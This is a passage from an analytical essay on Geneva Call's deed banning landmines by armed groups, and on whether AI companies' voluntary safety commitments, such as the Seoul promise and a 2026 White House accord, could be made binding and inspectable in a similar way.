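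In early 2012, signatories came from ten countries and territories, only two of which, India and Myanmar, are among the 13. No group had signed by then in the other eleven, which include Colombia, Mali, Nigeria and Pakistan. One would expect this pattern if the deed restrains groups, but also if Geneva Call had mostly signed up groups that were giving up mines anyway, while the heavy users didn't sign or formed later.

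### Why some groups sign and others refuse

Recognition is one attraction of signing. Alain Délétroz, Geneva Call's director, told the journalist Shada Islam in June 2026 that for many commanders the ceremony in Geneva is the first time a state institution has formally received them. His remark, in Islam's *What is "humanitarian diplomacy"*, supports the suspicion that signing offers a kind of status, regardless of the deed's text. This helps Geneva Call, which has little else to offer commanders in exchange for giving up mines.

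Groups also sign because mines hurt their own side. All of the first 34 signatories reported that the areas they controlled or operated in contained, or probably contained, mines or other unexploded munitions. Mines keep farmers off their fields and kill children, often among the people a rebel movement claims to represent. Geneva Call's Decrey Warner said in 2011 that South Sudan's leaders, while still rebels, had worried about the effects of mines on their people.

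Signing can bring help with mine clearance. In southern Sudan and Western Sahara, international organisations had done little or no clearance before the SPLM/A and the Polisario signed, and Bongard credits the signatures with getting programmes started. The prospect of such help gives a group a material reason to sign and, while the work continues, a reason not to lay new mines in the same ground.

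The remaining motive is military. Signatories accept in the deed's preamble that mines have "limited military utility" (Geneva Call, 2023). A movement with secure territory and other weapons can accept this more easily than a small force defending a camp against a larger army. The All Burma Students' Democratic Front, a rebel group in Myanmar, told Geneva Call in 2007 that it could not sign for the time being. It said it used mines only in self-defence and away from civilians, and removed them after fighting.

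Most of the heaviest users of mines did not sign. Bongard and Somer rank the FARC, the Tamil Tigers and the Karen National Liberation Army in Myanmar highest. None of them was on the list of signatories in late 2007, and by 2012 no group from Colombia or Sri Lanka had signed. In 2008 Bongard described Colombian guerrillas and Burmese opposition groups as major users and producers that were reluctant to give mines up. The deed has therefore been signed least in the places where it could have prevented the most casualties. The main exceptions are the PKK and the MILF, which had both used mines or been accused of it and were still fighting when they signed.

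### Turkey, Myanmar and Syria

The PKK announced in May 2025 that it would dissolve and end its armed struggle against Turkey. If it does, one of the deed's hardest tests will end without a clear result. Turkey never let Geneva Call investigate on its territory, so nobody can say with much confidence how well the PKK kept its promise during nearly two decades of war.

The war in Myanmar has grown much worse since the 2021 military coup. BNI's *Myanmar records world's highest landmine casualties*, an article from a network of local news outlets, cites Landmine Monitor figures showing that the number of people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants rose from 545 in 2022 to 1,003 in 2023 and 2,029 in 2024. The army makes and frequently uses mines, but ethnic armed organisations and the newer People's Defence Forces have laid them too.

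The term "ethnic armed organisations" covers some signatories, including the Chin National Front, which signed in 2006, and the Palaung State Liberation Front, which declared a stockpile when it signed in 2007. The Palaung group's armed wing, the Ta'ang National Liberation Army, took part in the large offensive against the junta in late 2023. The deed is now under most strain in Myanmar, because its signatories there are fighting for survival alongside allies who never signed and who use homemade mines freely. Country totals cannot show whether the signatories have refrained from using mines.

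Délétroz told Islam that 42 armed groups took part in the Syrian offensive that overthrew the Assad government in December 2024. He said that Geneva Call had trained 38 of them in humanitarian law over the previous ten years, and that they largely respected civilians and prisoners during the campaign. He acknowledged atrocities against Alawites and Druze, but said they came after the military operations. An assessment that credits the training for restraint during the offensive also has to count the later killings. Training also doesn't require a group to promise anything or accept inspection, as signing a deed does.

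Délétroz also said that Geneva Call had engaged close to 200 armed groups in the previous year and that almost all of them had changed their behaviour for the better. He gave one example, a group in eastern Congo that released 92 child soldiers and signed the deed on children. An outsider could in principle check that release. The claim about almost all of the 200 groups is much larger, and Délétroz was describing the work of the organisation he headed.

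### The European withdrawals

Support among states for the Ottawa Treaty, whose ban the deed copies, has meanwhile weakened. In late 2025 Landmine Monitor (2025) listed Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, as withdrawing. It also reported signs of new mine use by Ukraine, a treaty member, and noted the American decision in 2024 to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines. Casualties have also risen. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest number since 2020.

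None of this releases a signatory from the deed. The group acknowledges the treaty's norm in the preamble, but it makes its own promise in Article 1, and nothing in the text makes that promise depend on how many states belong to the treaty. The deed also has no withdrawal clause. States can leave the treaty on six months' notice, but a state at war when the notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. A similar rule for armed groups would keep most signatories bound for as long as they were fighting.

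Geneva Call has asked rebels to accept that mines are of little military use and that the world has renounced them. That case is now harder to make, because five European governments, none of them at war, have decided that they may need mines for their defence. A commander facing a stronger army can make the same argument with more urgency. In a statement published by Scoop as *UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk Gravely Alarmed By Steps To Withdraw*, Türk objected that states undermine humanitarian law if they accept its treaties in peacetime and leave them in war or over new security concerns. He was referring to states, but armed groups usually have to decide whether to give up mines while they are already at war.

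It is not yet clear how far the example has spread. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in December 2025 of a "race to the bottom", according to the UN's *Any weakening of the Ottawa Convention to ban landmines*. Other states have continued to join the treaty. Lebanon became the 162nd member in May 2026, according to The Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026). The treaty had the same number of members in September 2017.

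## Could AI companies be bound in the same way?

There seems to be no published proposal to apply the Deed of Commitment to AI companies. The closest idea goes in the opposite direction, from companies to armed groups. In *Taking Armed Groups Seriously* (2010), Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, suggested using methods from corporate auditing to check how armed groups behave.

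Like armed groups, AI companies are not parties to the treaties that states write. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) points to the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which states committed to bringing their technology laws into line with international law but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. Yet Chesterman writes that a few companies make many of the most important decisions, including what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards.

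### What AI companies have promised

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting publicly on their capabilities and limitations, and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep all eight until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

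At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further and agreed to each define thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable. Each promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not reduce the risks below its thresholds, as quoted in THE Journal's *16 Companies Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* (2024). Of the joint commitments, this one comes closest to the mine ban. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed it but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

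The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four layers:

1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
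2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that second date, in the wording Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

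Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The signers promised shutdown mechanisms, alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text was too weak. But the Paris Call shows that states and companies can sign the same document, which armed groups and states rarely do.

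### The record on the 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether companies keep such promises. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside testers or has a programme to detect insider threats. Each of the 16 companies scored one point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

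OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 54 per cent. The average for securing model weights was only 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

These figures measure public disclosure, which may differ from conduct. A company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret scores zero, and such secrecy can be sensible. Some of the 11 companies also had few models of their own to protect. The scores could also overstate a company's conduct, because the researchers accepted companies' own documents and used no leaks, press reports or outside analysis. Geneva Call can at least check its signatories' reports against other sources.

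Wang and colleagues found that the earliest companies to sign tended to score higher, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This raises the same selection problem as the mine ban, since these companies may have been doing much of the work before they promised anything. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, showing what they did to meet it and whether it changed their behaviour.

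It also found the wording too vague to score without further interpretation. Even the scope changed, from models more powerful than any then on the market in the July 2023 text to models more powerful than the signing company's own best one in the September 2023 text. A new flagship from a company behind the leaders could therefore fall under the September text but not the July one.

### The Seoul promise rewritten as a deed

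The table compares the Seoul promise and the White House accord with the main features of the mines deed.

| Feature | Mines deed (2000) | Seoul promise (2024) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise ban | Yes. Covers any device that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off | In part. Bans models above a risk threshold, but each company sets its own | No. Requires controls, without naming a model that companies must not build or release |
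| Advance consent to inspection | Yes, by Geneva Call and organisations associated with it | No. Companies explain how outsiders take part in risk assessment, if they do | In part. Each company hires an auditor or evaluator |
| Internal orders | Yes. Leaders must issue orders, train fighters and punish disobedience | In part. Companies assign responsibilities and resources | Largely. An internal team and a board committee oversee the controls |
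| Publicity | Geneva Call may publicise non-compliance | Companies report on themselves and may withhold sensitive information | The auditors report to the board committee |
| Custodian | Canton of Geneva | None, though the British government publishes the text and the companies' names | None, though the US president signed and the White House announces deadlines |

The companies have come closest to the deed on internal orders, which is unsurprising because they already have managers, written policies and the power to dismiss people. They are furthest from it on publicity, since an auditor who reports only to the board can find a serious breach without anyone outside the company learning of it.

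The accord's use of auditors is a real improvement on the Seoul commitments. But an AI company will choose and pay its own auditor, whereas an armed group that signs the deed neither chooses its inspector nor pays for the inspection. The accord is stricter than the deed in setting a deadline at all, but that deadline is for hiring an auditor, which is much less demanding than a deadline for passing an audit.

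Writing a precise ban is harder. A deed-style version of the Seoul promise would replace sixteen private thresholds with a single test. It might forbid companies to release any model that a named outside laboratory finds would give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. Like the deed's definition of a mine, this test would depend on what the model does, regardless of what its maker intended. But "substantial help" is a matter of degree, and two competent laboratories could disagree about it, just as the Moro Islamic Liberation Front and Geneva Call's investigators disagreed about a much simpler object, a string tied to a bomb.

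The Seoul wording also lets the company judge for itself whether the ban applies. The ban applies only if "mitigations cannot be applied" to bring the risks down, so the company can add a filter that blocks dangerous questions, conclude that the risk is now tolerable, and release the model. Under a deed, the outside laboratory would test the model with the filter in place and try to get around it.

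A promise not to "develop" a dangerous model is also hard to apply, because a company may learn what a model can do only after much of the training is done. The promise has to rest on forecasts or on tests during training, and an inspector would need access long before release.

### Companies are within reach of the law

National law is hard to enforce against rebels, but AI companies have registered offices, bank accounts and staff whom a court can summon. A government can pass a law to stop these companies from doing something, so a voluntary deed looks like a poor substitute.

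So far, the American government has chosen not to pass such a law. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the accord's launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them. Duball adds that Congress is at an impasse. Chesterman shows that national rules can also change quickly. The Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025, and the next administration declined to enforce them and moved to rescind them. While law is absent or unstable, a deed could serve some of the same purposes.

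A deed for AI companies could delay legislation by persuading lawmakers that they need not act. Armed groups' commitments do not carry this risk, because they do not take the place of a statute that would otherwise have bound the group. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when nothing has changed. Chesterman notes that companies have increasingly accepted regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals in practice. The White House's 2023 text partly addresses the risk by tying the commitments to the arrival of regulation. A deed could go further and oblige companies not to lobby against laws that would make the same promises compulsory.

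Courts can also enforce some of the promises that companies make voluntarily, which they could never do for the mines deed. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, but general claims are likely to escape enforcement. In its *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae*, filed in support of oil companies accused of misleading environmental advertising, the FTC argues that advertisements about a company's reputation and sustainability are "puffery", too vague to deceive a reasonable buyer. By that reasoning, a company would not be bound by saying "we develop AI responsibly", whereas "an outside laboratory tested this model before release" is a factual claim that may be false. The FTC also argues that a regulator must show that a statement mattered to consumers, which may be hard for the Seoul commitments because many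 chatbot users have never heard of them.

It is uncertain how willing the FTC is to bring such cases. According to Stan, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the White House task force that agreed the December deadlines with the companies. When Trump listed the agencies that would catch bad actors in AI, he did not include the FTC.

Contract law could also bind AI companies. American courts usually enforce a promise as a contract only if the other side gave something in return, and the public gave nothing for the Seoul commitments. A company could get round this by writing the promise into its contracts with customers. English law also recognises the deed poll, a formal document in which one party binds itself without receiving anything, and the people it is meant to benefit can sue on it. Geneva Call's document is also called a deed, but no court enforces it, whereas an AI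 company could sign one that is enforceable in court.

California has turned a version of the Seoul promise into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and allows fines of up to one million dollars for a violation. Each company writes its own framework, so a cautious lawyer may advise it to promise less.

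### A more valuable thing to give up

Signatories of the mines deed accept that mines have limited military utility. No AI company would declare that advanced models have limited commercial utility, because it sells those models. A rebel movement can give up mines and still fight for its cause with rifles, but an AI company that gives up its best model may lose its customers and investors.

The comparison is more balanced if the promise is narrow. The Seoul commitments leave a company free to sell every model whose risks it can control, just as the deed leaves an armed group free to use charges that a fighter detonates by remote control. The promise usually costs a company little, but it becomes expensive in the case it was made for, when a company has spent a fortune training a model and then finds that it cannot make the model safe. The Polisario Front gave up its mines during a long ceasefire,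 whereas AI companies are still competing with each other.

If one AI company holds back a model, a less careful competitor may take its place, and the public may be no safer. Armed groups face a similar problem because their enemies may keep using mines, but groups that sign the deed must give up mines anyway. Companies would probably want something closer to a treaty. The Ottawa Treaty took effect only after 40 states had ratified it, and a company's deed could likewise take effect only after a set number of competitors had signed.

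The competitors would have to include Chinese companies. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI safety commitments that strongly resemble the international ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Similar promises on both sides give each country's companies slightly less reason to fear restraint, but the effect is small as long as neither side can check the other's conduct.

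Competition law is another obstacle. Companies that agree among themselves to limit what they build may be breaking rules against cartels, and some AI companies have asked the US government for an exemption. FTC Chair Ferguson doubted their sincerity in seeking regulation and an exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The deed's form might help, because each armed group makes its promise alone. If each AI company did the same, the companies could argue that they had made no agreement with one another. A court might still treat identical promises, arranged through one intermediary and conditional on each other, as an agreement.

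### Finding a breach

Outsiders may be unable to see that a company has ignored its own risk threshold, especially if it uses the model only internally. In that respect, the breach would resemble hiding a stockpile of mines more than laying them.

In other ways the inspector's job would be easier. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and their offices are not in a war zone. AI companies also keep test results, computer logs and email. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored security concerns its staff had raised months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now faces a class action over the incident. An inspector with a right to the information and reports needed for monitoring, as in Article 3 of the deed, could have asked for the emails before the hack.

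An inspector must be able to test the model as well as read documents. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into models this complex. That is true for an inspector who arrives after release and has only a week, but less so for a permanent team with its own specialists. Such a team would cost far more than Geneva Call's occasional field visits.

Governments could help or hinder inspections of AI companies. Turkey and India kept Geneva Call's staff out, and a government that regards advanced AI as a military asset might likewise refuse to let foreign inspectors examine it. Chesterman reports that the Trump administration has provided for its own review of models before release, but companies take part voluntarily and the benchmarking process is classified, so an inspector working for the public could not use the results. But a government can also order a company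 to admit inspectors, which no government could do for Geneva Call in rebel territory. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

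### Two corporate precedents

In April 2018, 34 technology companies, led by Microsoft, announced the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, in which they promised to protect their users everywhere and not to help governments launch cyberattacks on innocent citizens and enterprises. The second promise resembles the mine ban because it names something the companies will not do. Amazon, Apple and Google were not among the first to sign, although the membership later passed 150. The companies agreed to report publicly on their progress but gave outsiders no right to inspect them. Any help with a cyberattack would be given in secret, so the lack of known breaches is very little evidence that the companies have kept their promise.

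Private security companies went further, and their case more closely resembles the deed. After guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad in 2007, governments and the industry came under pressure to set rules for armed contractors. In Geneva in 2010, 58 companies signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers, which limits the use of force and requires companies to vet and train their staff. More than 700 had signed by 2013.

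That year the code gained a monitoring body, the International Code of Conduct Association, also in Geneva. Governments, companies and civil society organisations share control of it. It certifies members, monitors their work in the field, receives complaints, and can suspend or expel a company. About 135 companies joined at the start, roughly a fifth of those that had signed the code. Some of the others had gone out of business or had never done much private security work, but the drop suggests that many more companies will make a promise when nobody checks whether they keep it. AI companies have mostly made commitments of this unchecked kind.

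Customers gave security companies a reason to accept monitoring. The US State Department said in 2013 that it expected to require membership from companies bidding for its main contract to protect diplomats, and Swiss law obliges certain security companies to adhere to the code. Geneva Call has no such contracts to offer armed groups. Governments that buy AI could make inspection a condition of purchase, but they would have less leverage than they had over security companies, because those companies depended heavily on government work, while AI companies also sell to businesses and the public.
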